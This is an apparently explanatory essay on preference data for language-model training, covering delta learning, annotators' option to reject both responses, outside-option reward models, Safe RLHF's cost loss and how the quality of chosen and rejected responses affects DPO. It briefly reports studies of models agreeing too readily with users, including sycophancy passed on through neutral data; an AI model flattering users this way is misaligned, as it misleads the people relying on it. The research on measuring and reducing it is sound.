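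The habits were easy to find. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting perfectly separated the chosen from the rejected responses for one pair of models. During training, the policy learned to rank the single-pair responses more accurately than the original ones, but it did not do better on benchmarks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which training on larger-over-smaller pairs passes on a tendency to agree with the user, even though the data is neutral.

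These results don't refute those of Geng and colleagues, because Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. The original dataset also differs from the new ones in its labels and probably in the quality of its chosen responses, so style may not account for the whole difference. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain, which they consider impractical for such varied prompts.

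They tested their explanation indirectly by using nine models instead of two, still without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. For Qwen2-1.5B, the gain rose from 0.55 points with the average single pair of models to 1.45 with all nine. For Gemma2-2B, it rose from 0.82 to 2.00. Using nine models helped Qwen1.5-4B a little and Mistral-7B not at all, and the judged dataset still did much better.

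## The view that someone must judge whether either response is acceptable

Delta learning doesn't need a judge, because the larger model's response is always the chosen one. The fourth view is that even a perfect comparison of two responses doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. More comparisons can't show this either, because a preference between two bad responses is recorded the same way as a preference between two good ones. Supporters of this view want annotators to make an absolute judgement as well as a comparison, but they disagree about what to do with a pair when both responses fail.

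### Letting annotators reject both responses

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets let annotators decline to choose between two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then pick one of six degrees of preference, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better". They left out ties so that annotators would look harder at small differences. The only alternative to stating a preference was "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

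Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept this option for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs. They told annotators to use it only if both responses scored 2 or less out of 5 for helpfulness. The guidelines describe a response rated 2 as borderline but "still usable and helpful in a small way", so the label can cover pairs that some users would tolerate.

Neither dataset uses the label for training. In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators judged each pair, and a single "neither valid" mark was enough to remove it. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of rejecting both responses in a borderline pair, three annotators will remove it 27% of the time and five will remove it 41% of the time.

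There is little evidence on how often annotators used the "neither valid" label. In HelpSteer2, fewer than 10% of pairs had fewer than three usable annotations, in some cases because annotators had skipped the task. This figure doesn't limit how many pairs were marked "neither valid", because a pair with one such mark out of five would still have four usable annotations. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators also had to flag and skip prompts beyond the models' capabilities, such as requests to summarise a web page, so they never compared responses to many of the prompts on which both would have failed.

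The HelpSteer2 data also show that absolute ratings and comparisons contain different information. Wang and colleagues found that the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with preference strength (r = 0.90). But when the two ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

Combining helpfulness ratings with comparisons also improved the reward model, which was trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better response, it scored 91.5 when trained on comparisons alone and 92.7 when trained first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. RewardBench only tests ranking, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The later training on comparisons also does nothing to preserve the zero point that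 the model learned from the ratings.

### Pairs of two unsafe responses

The problem is easiest to see in safety data. Suppose a user asks how to break into a car, and both responses explain how. The response with clearer instructions is probably more helpful, so a dataset that records only which response was more helpful would train the model to give those instructions.

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, avoids this by recording whether each response is safe, separately from which is more helpful and which is less harmful. A developer can therefore drop pairs with two unsafe responses, or use only the comparison of harm. HelpSteer3 avoided the question by filtering out potentially unsafe tasks before annotation.

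Safe RLHF, a training method from the same university, uses the safety labels and the comparisons together. It trains a cost model, which is like a reward model except that it scores harm. If both responses are unsafe and the first is more harmful, the loss for their costs $C_1$ and $C_2$ is

$$-\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(C_1) - \log\sigma(C_2).$$

The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the cost of each unsafe response above zero. For a safe response, the sign inside σ flips, so its cost is pushed below zero. If both responses are unsafe, costs of 3 and 2 give the same comparison term as costs of −2 and −3, about 0.31. But the other terms add only 0.18 for the positive costs and 5.2 for the negative ones, so training strongly favors positive costs for both responses. Each of these extra terms is equivalent to a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is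 zero.

### A reward model with an outside option

Rho and Lee (2025) apply a similar idea to quality in general in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They point out that HelpSteer2 used its "neither valid" label only to clean the data, and propose training a reward model on such rejections instead. Their model comes from economics, where a buyer comparing two cars also has the "outside option" of buying neither.

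They assume that an annotator's liking for a response is its reward plus some random noise, and that the annotator picks whichever option comes out highest, including the option of rejecting everything. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, as is standard in such models, and rejecting everything has a reward of zero, then

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

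The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the weight of the outside option. Here are two pairs with the same difference in reward:

| Rewards | Better one chosen | Worse one chosen | Both rejected | Better one's share when either is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

An ordinary preference dataset provides enough information to estimate only the last column. When annotators have the outside option of rejecting both responses, adding a constant to both rewards changes how often they choose that option, so the data determine the constant.

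A positive reward means that an annotator who saw only that response would accept it more often than not. The standard for acceptance can vary between prompts, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't tolerate in an answer about tax law. The model learns only how far each response is above or below the standard, without estimating the standard separately. Scores for different prompts are therefore comparable in that a reward of 1 always means a 73% chance of acceptance.

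This depends on keeping the annotators' original share of rejections. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 60% of pairs, choose the first in 20%, and choose the second in 20%. A builder who resamples the data to make the three outcomes equally common adds log 3, or about 1.1, to every reward, so a response with a true reward of −1 looks acceptable. Removing every "neither valid" pair, as NVIDIA did, goes further and leaves no zero point. Rho and Lee say that a high share of rejections is a sign that the model writing the responses needs more work, and that builders shouldn't correct it by resampling.

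The assumption about noise is harder to accept. Each response gets independent noise, so every extra response is another chance for the annotator to like something. If every response has a reward of −1, then by the formula annotators reject a single response 73% of the time, a pair 58% and a batch of ten only 21%. The last figure might be right for ten very different answers, but it can't be right for ten near-copies of the same mistake, which sampling from one model often produces. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation and note that similar options would need a more complex model.

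### Sampling until a response clears a threshold

If a reward model's zero point separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones, a system can return nothing when every response is poor. Best-of-N selection always returns a response, and on hard prompts drawing more samples can make the result worse, because the reward model might overrate any of the extra bad responses.

Rho and Lee's alternative splits a budget of 32 samples into two batches of 16. After the first batch, the system returns the best response if its score clears a threshold, and otherwise draws the second batch. If no response from either batch clears the threshold, the system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

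A threshold of zero makes the system fast. To make it reliable, they raise the threshold as the number of samples grows, using scores from prompts on which the model struggles. They draw 150 responses to each prompt and apply a statistical test, which in practice labels a prompt as hard if at most one of the 150 scores above zero. If $F(r)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score $r$ or less, the threshold $\tau_N$ for $N$ samples satisfies

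$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

Suppose 0.5% of responses to hard prompts score above zero. The best of 32 responses would then score above zero 15% of the time. The formula raises the threshold until the best of 32 clears it only 0.5% of the time, the same rate as a single response at a threshold of zero. In the experiment, this gave thresholds of 0.60 for 16 samples and 0.75 for 32.

The experiment used a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as acceptable. Rho and Lee simulated annotators' choices by adding noise to these scores. With standard best-of-N selection, increasing N from 1 to 32 samples raised the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model approved from 104 to 210. The table compares that baseline with the two versions of the new method.

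| Method | Approved responses that were unacceptable | Acceptable responses approved | Unacceptable responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 12.0% | 95.4% | 54.1% |
| Two batches of 16, raised threshold | 5.7% | 65.7% | 15.8% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 13.0% | 95.4% | 54.0% |

The raised threshold cut false approvals from 210 to 63, which Rho and Lee describe as a 70% reduction in reliability failures. This was partly because it approved far fewer responses. The share of unacceptable responses among those it approved fell by about half. It also rejected 548 acceptable responses, compared with 74 for the baseline, or more than three additional rejections for each false approval it prevented. That could be a reasonable trade for a medical chatbot but a poor one for a summariser. The version with a threshold of zero mainly saved time, cutting the average from 7.98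 to 6.16 seconds.

Rho and Lee didn't try a single batch of 32 with the raised threshold, which would have shown whether the reliability gain needs two batches. Their simulated annotators also followed the model's formula by construction, so the experiment doesn't test whether people reject responses the way the formula predicts. The noise was large enough that even two continuations with the lowest possible sentiment score would both be rejected only 58% of the time. The reward model still learned a usable threshold from this data, which is encouraging, but real annotators would be a much better test.

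### Absolute labels in policy training

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, use absolute scores to decide what the policy should learn from each pair. The loss in their method, Diverse Preference Learning, has three parts. One imitates the chosen response, as in supervised fine-tuning, one widens the gap between the two responses, and one makes the rejected response less likely. For UltraFeedback they used GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10, with 7 as the line for an acceptable response and 4 as the line below which a response fails. These are the weights for some of the possible pairs:

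| Scores of the two responses | Imitate chosen | Widen gap | Push down rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 7 or more, one below 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both from 4 to just under 7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Both below 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a pair of responses scores 9 and 8, the policy now imitates the one that scored 9. When a pair scores 3 and 2, the policy moves away from the one that scored 2, but the method leaves the one that scored 3 alone, even though it failed by the same standard.

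Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and had GPT-4o pick the best response from six systems. The better of the two versions of their method won 21.3% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 17.1% for the best existing method they tested. They didn't compare their method with DPO, and their main experiments don't include a run that uses the same three-part loss but weights every pair equally.

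Their results on summaries suggest that the absolute scores may not explain the gain. That dataset had no quality scores, so Nath and colleagues sorted the pairs by the annotators' confidence in their comparisons. Confidence doesn't measure absolute quality, because an annotator can be very confident that one bad summary is better than another. Yet the method's lead over the same rival was larger on this task, at 22.9% to 15.2%, so the three-part loss may matter more than the judgement of what is acceptable.

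Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. Each training example is a single response labeled desirable or undesirable, and training makes that response more or less likely relative to how far the policy has moved overall. Two bad responses to the same prompt can therefore both be labeled undesirable. A builder loses this advantage by splitting preference pairs and labeling every chosen response desirable. Rho and Lee complain that researchers often assume chosen responses are desirable without saying so.

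Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) needs no chosen responses. It trains the policy away from responses that people have labelled as bad, contrasting them with the model's own samples. This suits prompts for which nobody has a good answer, but it relies on the model's samples being better than the bad responses.

Anchored Preference Optimization uses a different kind of absolute information: whether the chosen response is better than what the policy already generates. If it is, training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. If it isn't, training lowers the likelihood of both, and lowers that of the rejected one more. As with the filter of Morimura and colleagues, the standard is low when the policy is weak.

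For Llama 3, Meta let annotators edit the chosen response to improve it, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. If both original responses are poor, a good edit supplies an acceptable answer. Editing takes much more work than ticking a box, and the annotator has to know what a good answer looks like.

### Pass-or-fail tests for personal advice

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, build training pairs from pass-or-fail judgements to stop models from siding too readily with users who describe a personal conflict. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the model identifies three other people with a stake in the situation. It then simulates those people and the user, who each judge ten candidate responses, accepting or vetoing each one. Each training pair has a chosen response that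 everyone accepted and a rejected response that at least one of them vetoed.

"Chosen" therefore means that the response passed a narrow test. The simulated people consider only whether it supports or criticises the user, so a badly written response can pass.

In the first round with Qwen3-8B, about 85% of the responses that explicitly endorsed the user's action and 84% of those that explicitly challenged it received a veto from at least one simulated person. If each of ten candidates had an independent 85% chance of a veto, about a fifth of the prompts would have no acceptable response and yield no pair. To make this less likely, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the model write some candidates from another person's point of view.

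This wasn't enough for Llama 3.1 8B, whose simulated people vetoed every response, so there was nothing to train on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then had a coding agent adjust the prompts and settings for each new model. The agent could, for example, remove the user's vote or add guidelines on when to veto. Adjusting the setup until enough responses pass is a sensible way to get a method working, but it means the standard for an acceptable response is no longer entirely absolute.

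The accept-or-veto judgements did much better than ordinary comparisons. Among responses to statements of harmful intent that took an explicit position, the untrained Qwen3-8B endorsed the user's action 52% of the time. Training on pairs in which the model picked the response it preferred raised this to 59%, while training on the accept-or-veto pairs lowered it to 3%. But the two versions also differ in whose point of view counts, so a fairer test would have the simulated people compare responses instead of accepting or vetoing them.

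Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also applied a fixed test before grading any method's responses. Small models sometimes criticise the grammar of a user's message or continue it as a story, so a language-model judge checks whether each response engages with the user's situation, regardless of quality. If a response fails, the model tries again, and after five failures the researchers drop the prompt from that model's results. They call this rejection sampling, which fits the statistical meaning if every response's acceptance probability is either 1 or 0. The kept responses follow the model's own distribution, restricted to responses that pass.

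The limit of five tries has a much larger effect on models that often fail the test. A model with a 50% chance of passing on a given prompt has only a 3% chance of failing all five tries and losing the prompt, but that rises to 33% for a model with a 20% chance of passing and 59% for one with a 10% chance. Some of the prompting methods failed often, so the paper's scores for different methods don't all cover the same prompts. The paper reports how many prompts each method lost, so readers can judge how much this matters.

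### Annotators with different standards

One objection to absolute judgements is that annotators apply different standards. Two people may agree that one essay is better than another while disagreeing about whether either deserves a pass. In HelpSteer2, the agreement score was 0.878 for the final preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

But the preferences were that consistent only after a lot of cleaning, and the raw preferences had an agreement score of just 0.489. NVIDIA kept the three most similar annotations for each pair, then removed pairs where those three still disagreed widely or showed no clear favourite. Comparisons can also depend on who makes them. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor mostly called one response "better", while those from another gave ratings closer to a tie on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors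 may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second vendor's prompts may have been easier.

Detailed guidelines, such as HelpSteer3's description of each point on its scale in a sentence or two, can reduce disagreement about absolute quality, but they can't remove real differences in what people will accept. Suppose a response has a reward of 2 for lenient annotators and −2 for strict ones, with equal numbers of each. Shown the response alone, the lenient annotators accept it 88% of the time and the strict ones 12% of the time. The average is 50%, so Rho and Lee's model would learn a reward of zero and treat the response as borderline, although neither group sees it that way. Collecting several verdicts on each response and storing them with the annotators' identities would reveal the split.

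### Losing the hardest prompts

Another objection is that removing pairs with two unacceptable responses mostly removes hard prompts. Suppose that half the prompts in a dataset are easy, with a 90% chance that any one response is acceptable, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Both responses fail on 1% of the easy prompts and 81% of the hard ones. Once those pairs are removed, hard prompts make up only 16% of the data. The average quality of the chosen responses goes up, but the model gets little training on the prompts where it most needs to improve.

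Drawing 16 responses instead of two before giving up on a hard prompt reduces the chance that all of them fail from 81% to 19%. This takes more compute and requires a judge that can find the one or two acceptable responses without also approving bad ones. The reward model in Rho and Lee's experiment had trouble doing this.

A builder who removes the failed pairs from policy training can still use them to train a reward model with an outside option, which learns from them where the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses is.

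A builder could keep hard prompts in policy training by getting acceptable answers from a stronger model or a human editor. The chosen responses to these prompts would then come from a different source than the rejected ones, so the policy could learn the source's habits instead of what makes its answers better. Curci and colleagues found the same problem with larger-over-smaller pairs.

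## Does training on two poor responses help or harm?

Suppose two responses to a prompt score 3 and 2 out of ten. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, the comparison is valid but of little use, because a good policy would almost never write either response. If the quality of the chosen response limits what a model can learn, training on the pair should help very little, and it could harm a model that already writes better answers. Supporters of delta learning expect a gain, provided that whatever makes the 3 better than the 2 would also improve a better answer. Someone who requires chosen responses to meet a minimum score would leave the pair out of policy training, or use it only to make failing responses less likely.

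### Lowering both responses with the gap held fixed

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *AIR*. They took conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, and gathered responses from 17 open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response individually from 0 to 9. Each prompt had eight scored responses, four from the student (the model to be trained) and four from other models. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues also used.

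They sorted the pairs into three groups by the score of the chosen response: 8 or more, exactly 7, and 6 or less. They also controlled the mix of score gaps, so the rejected responses got worse along with the chosen ones. For example, a pair scored 9 and 7 would belong to the top group, and a pair scored 3 and 1 to the bottom group.

After DPO, the model trained on the top group scored 9.35 points higher overall across six benchmarks than the one trained on the bottom group. Four of the benchmarks use a language-model judge, and the other two (LiveBench and the Eurus suite) mostly check answers objectively. The lead was 17.1 points on ArenaHard, a judged set of 500 difficult user prompts, and 9.22 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Pan and colleagues, using a different scorer, also found a clear gain on AlpacaEval when both responses were better and the gap between them stayed nearly constant. The top group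 also did best when He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the scorer.

A lead of 9.35 points doesn't show that the poor pairs did harm. In a separate run on 14,000 pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, the student's ArenaHard score rose from 13.8 to 35.4. If the top group did about as well, the bottom group ended up near 18, which is still an improvement. The same calculation puts the bottom group's overall average at 34.6, almost level with the untrained model's 34.0, though the two averages may not cover the same benchmarks. I think the poor pairs probably gave a small benefit or none.

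The thresholds came from the distribution of scores, so a response in the bottom group wasn't necessarily bad. In a scoring guide that He and colleagues used for another experiment, 6 and 7 mean a strong response with minor flaws, 4 and 5 an adequate one, and 2 and 3 a poor one. The student's own responses averaged 6.69, so the chosen responses in the bottom group were below its usual level, but some were probably decent.

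The groups probably differed in their prompts as well. Fifteen of the 17 models had average scores between 6.1 and 7.2, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion-parameter student by less than half a point. With averages this close, whether a response scores a 6 or an 8 may depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In one conversation printed in the paper, the user asks about a marketing course, but the earlier replies are about lemon juice. A low score on a prompt like that is weak evidence about the model's ability, and training on such prompts may be less useful whatever the quality of the responses.

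### Pairs with equal scores

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, ran DPO separately on two sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Both responses in a pair had the same high score in one set and the same low score in the other. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so the numbers aren't comparable with those of Pan and colleagues.

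| Model | Before training | Equal high scores | Equal low scores | Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.73 | 2.68 | 2.88 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.39 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 5.14 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, but only Mistral's results fit that, since LLaMA did slightly better with the low-quality pairs. Both differences are under one point, and the standard errors for the untrained models are about 1.0 for LLaMA and 0.4 for Mistral. The choice of model mattered more than the quality of the pairs, as both sets made LLaMA worse and Mistral better.

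DPO has almost nothing to learn from pairs like these. If two responses are equally good, the choice between them is close to a coin flip. Let $d$ be the difference between their implicit rewards. The expected loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$, where the policy starts. The best policy is therefore the reference policy, whether the responses are both excellent or both terrible. Any effect has to come from chance imbalances in the labels, from differences that the scores missed, or from some habit in how the dataset breaks ties. At the paper's usual batch size of 128, 2,000 pairs also amount to only 16 training steps.

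The equal-score result is therefore compatible with He and colleagues' result. Their pairs had a score gap, so the model had a difference to learn. The quality of the responses could affect how useful that difference was, which can't be tested with equal-score pairs.

Absolute quality matters more if the model imitates the chosen response. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO method runs DPO on pairs with a clear gap, then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. With 7,387 pairs in the supervised stage, LLaMA's win rate was 14.42%. When they moved the threshold so that about half the dataset went to that stage, the win rate fell to 3.80%. Supervised fine-tuning on all the chosen responses gave a win rate of 0.27%, far below the untrained model's. The method selects pairs for imitation by their gap alone, so two equally bad responses would qualify.

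### Poor compared with what?

The studies use "poor" in different senses, and their other choices differ too.

| Study | What counted as poor | Scorer | Student | Benchmarks | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Chosen response scored 6 or less out of 9 | Llama-3.1-70B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Six, four with a judge | 0.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | Chosen response ranked fourth of five | Skywork reward model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval and four others | 0.1 |
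| Geng and colleagues | Chosen response from a model no stronger than the student | Model size, checked with GPT-4o | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of eleven | Tuned, following Tülu 3 |
| Pang and colleagues | Both responses with the same low score | UltraFeedback's ratings | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.01 |

If "poor" means worse than the other available data, training on poor pairs usually helps, but less than training on better ones. Even the lowest tier of chosen responses that Pan and colleagues built from UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 25.8%, which is more than half of the gain from the best tier. Their claim that chosen quality matters most is about how much a model improves, so it doesn't imply that training on poor pairs makes a model worse.

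Their tiers also don't measure quality against a fixed standard, because each response was ranked against others to the same prompt. A quarter of the "best" responses have reward scores below −4.19, while a quarter of the "low" ones score above −3.00. Reward scores from different prompts may not be comparable, but this much overlap suggests that some "low" responses were good answers to easy prompts and some "best" ones were bad answers to hard prompts.

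The poorest pairs did some harm on IFEval. Training on the two UltraFeedback datasets with the lowest chosen scores lowered the student's IFEval score from 74.3 to 73.8 and 72.3, although both improved its AlpacaEval score. The drop was larger with the lowest tier from Open Assistant 2, which had an average chosen score of −7.01 and a gap of only about one point between chosen and rejected responses. A judge may reward an answer for sounding better even if it ignores an instruction, whereas IFEval uses code to check whether the answer followed the instructions.

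If "poor" means worse than the student, training on two poor responses can help. The best evidence is an experiment in which Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B paired with responses from the 0.5B model. The 1.5B model is no better than Tülu on ten of the eleven benchmarks, all but MATH. Training on the pairs improved Tülu's scores on eight of those ten and lowered them on the other two, which both test coding. The average gain over the ten was 1.35 points, about a quarter of the 5.2 points gained with the original Tülu 3 preference data.

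The results for the 3B model are harder to interpret because it is better than Tülu on some benchmarks and worse on others. It scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval and Tülu scores 12.2, so its responses weren't poor by that measure. Training on them raised Tülu's score to 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best chosen responses. Training on responses from the 1.5B model, which scores 7.2, raised Tülu's score only to 15.8. These results from Geng and colleagues agree with those of Pan and colleagues, who found the strongest effect of chosen quality on AlpacaEval, although the gap between the two models also changed.

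Much of this does not show in the eleven-benchmark average, because a ten-point gain on AlpacaEval raises the average by less than one point. Better chosen responses will therefore seem less beneficial in a study that relies on the average than in one that focuses on AlpacaEval.

The 3B model is weaker than Tülu on four benchmarks (IFEval, PopQA, BBH and DROP). Training Tülu on the 3B model's responses raised its scores on these by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 8.1 on the other seven. The Tülu 3 data, whose chosen responses are much stronger, produced nearly the same split, 2.8 and 7.5 points. The 3B model's weakness on the four benchmarks therefore hardly reduced Tülu's gains. Preference training seems to have little effect on some of these benchmarks whatever the data.

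The choice of β probably explains less. Both He et al. and Pan et al. used 0.1, while Geng et al. tuned their settings, which may have helped them get more out of weak data. A smaller β lets training move the policy further before the weight on a pair shrinks. With β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 10, but with β = 0.01 the gap has to reach 100. When both responses are poor, moving further could make the model much better than the chosen response, or it could exaggerate a harmless habit until it becomes a problem.

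### When both answers are wrong

None of these comparisons shows what happens when both responses fail a fixed standard. Yao and colleagues came closest when they improved a model by training it on pairs of wrong answers, with one marked as better, but they chose tasks whose wrong answers have a natural order.

A pair of wrong answers can help even without such an order if the student is more likely to write the rejected one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 40%, a common mistake 40% and a rare mistake 20%. As in the earlier lookup-table example, a training step multiplies the chosen answer's probability by $e^{0.1}$ and the rejected one's by $e^{-0.1}$, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to one. The right answer's probability rises to 40.7% if the rare mistake is chosen over the common one, and falls to 39.1% if the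 common mistake is chosen over the rare one.

In general, with $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and a step of size δ, the right answer gains when the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one gains:

$$p_r\,(1-e^{-\delta}) > p_c\,(e^{\delta}-1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_r > e^{\delta}\,p_c.$$

For small steps, this means that a pair of wrong answers helps if the student currently favours the worse one. It also means that repeated training on the same pair eventually stops helping, as the rejected answer becomes rare and the chosen one common. A real model shares parameters between answers, so an update against one mistake may also weaken a correct answer that resembles it.

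Unlike a policy, a reward model doesn't write responses, so it can't learn to write bad ones. When it selects the best of several answers to a hard prompt, all of them may be poor. Removing every pair of poor responses from its training data could plausibly make it less accurate on such comparisons. Anthropic's early preference model was similarly less accurate on pairs of high-scoring responses, which were rare in its training data. A builder might therefore have good reason to keep a pair for the reward model but drop it from policy training.

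### An experiment that would decide the matter

The main results of He and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues all come from the same student model. With only one student, a response's quality and its distance from the student's level differ only by a constant. If poor chosen responses do harm, it is impossible to tell from these results whether they do so because they are bad or because this student already writes better ones.

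A better experiment would train at least three students of different strength on the same pairs, so that a given chosen response is above one student's level and below another's. It would vary the quality of the chosen response and the gap separately, then fit something like

$$\text{gain} = a_s + b\,q + c\,g + k\,\max(0,\,s-q),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the chosen response, $g$ is the gap, $s$ is the student's own level on the same scale, and $a_s$ is a separate baseline for each student. A large $b$ would support Pan and colleagues, and a large $c$ with a small $b$ would support delta learning. A clearly negative $k$ would mean that responses below the student's level do extra harm. If there is a fixed standard that matters, gains should drop at the same value of $q$ for every student.

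Two scorers are necessary because selecting responses by a noisy score also selects for errors in that score. Some responses will land in the lowest group only because the scorer underrated them. One scorer should therefore sort the pairs into groups and the other should measure $q$ and $g$, and then they should swap roles. The final evaluation needs a third judge and tests that code can check.

The pairs in every group should also share the same prompts and the same mix of source models. He and colleagues took every chosen response from other models and every rejected one from the student, and the student's average score on three benchmarks fell from 16.9 to 15.9. With a balanced mix, it rose to 29.4. The chosen responses in the failed run had high scores, so researchers who ignored their source could have misidentified the cause of the failure.

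On a scale from 0 to 9, a chosen response with a score of 2 can beat the rejected one by at most 2 points, so the main comparison would have to use small gaps. Three quality levels, two gaps, three students, two values of β and three random seeds make 108 runs, or 216 with the scorers' roles swapped. Pang and colleagues put one training run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters at about three GPU-hours, so 216 runs would take roughly 650. Generating and scoring enough responses to fill every group would probably be harder, especially on prompts where the strongest student rarely fails and the weakest rarely succeeds.

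## How poor should the rejected response be?

Most of the evidence on poor pairs concerns the chosen response. But a dataset builder who samples many responses to a prompt also has to pick the rejected one, and a large batch can contain anything from a nearly correct response to nonsense.

A rejected response can be poor in three senses. A judge may give it a low score, the reference policy may be unlikely to write it, or it may differ a lot from the chosen response in wording, length or content. A response can be poor in one sense but not the others. For example, a maths solution with a slip in the last line gets a low score, but the reference policy may well write it, and it differs from the correct solution by only a few characters. A string of random words is poor in all three senses. Most datasets vary all three at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

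### Picking a pair from N samples

Dataset builders generally use one of three rules to pair responses. In best against worst, the chosen response is the highest-scoring one and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one. In best against random, the chosen response is still the highest-scoring one, but the rejected response is drawn at random from the others. A minimum-gap rule keeps every pair whose scores differ by more than a set amount.

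Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared all three. Their own method uses a minimum gap. It samples 16 responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, scores them with a reward model, and keeps a pair with rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$ if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta,$$

where τ sets the scale and η is the threshold. Thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 require gaps of at least 1.39τ, 1.73τ and 2.20τ. Khaki and colleagues call this rejection sampling because it discards pairs with small gaps, though it has little in common with the statistical method.

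Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the number that pass depends on how much the rewards vary. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, about 26 pairs pass a threshold of 0.85. With half that standard deviation, fewer than two do. The rule therefore concentrates training on prompts where the model's responses vary in quality and skips prompts where they are all about equally good or bad.

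Khaki and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and from WebGPT's questions. The minimum-gap rule did best on both, followed by pairing the best response with the worst. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations, pairing the best response with a random one did worse than no preference training. They attribute this to cases in which the random response happens to be good. With 16 samples, the random response is one of the three best after the chosen one 20% of the time.

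The minimum-gap rule's better results are harder to interpret, because it can take many pairs from one prompt while the other two take only one. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 improved the results, but lowering it again to 0.80 made them slightly worse in two cases. More pairs seem to help until the gaps become too small, though Khaki and colleagues also suspect that training on so much data didn't converge.

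### Why best against worst changes with N

Drawing more samples makes the best response better and the worst response worse. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of $N$ lies on average

$$N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below $z$. The worst lies equally far below the mean.

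| Samples | Expected best | Expected worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.16 | −1.16 | 2.33 |
| 16 | +1.77 | −1.77 | 3.53 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −2.51 | 5.02 |
| 200 | +2.75 | −2.75 | 5.49 |

If a model's responses to a prompt average 6 out of ten with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score of the worst response drops from about 4.8 with five samples to 3.3 with 200. A distribution with a long lower tail would push it down further. When the best response is instead paired with a random one from the rest, the rejected response stays close to the average as the number of samples $N$ grows. With 16 samples, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is then only 1.88 standard deviations.

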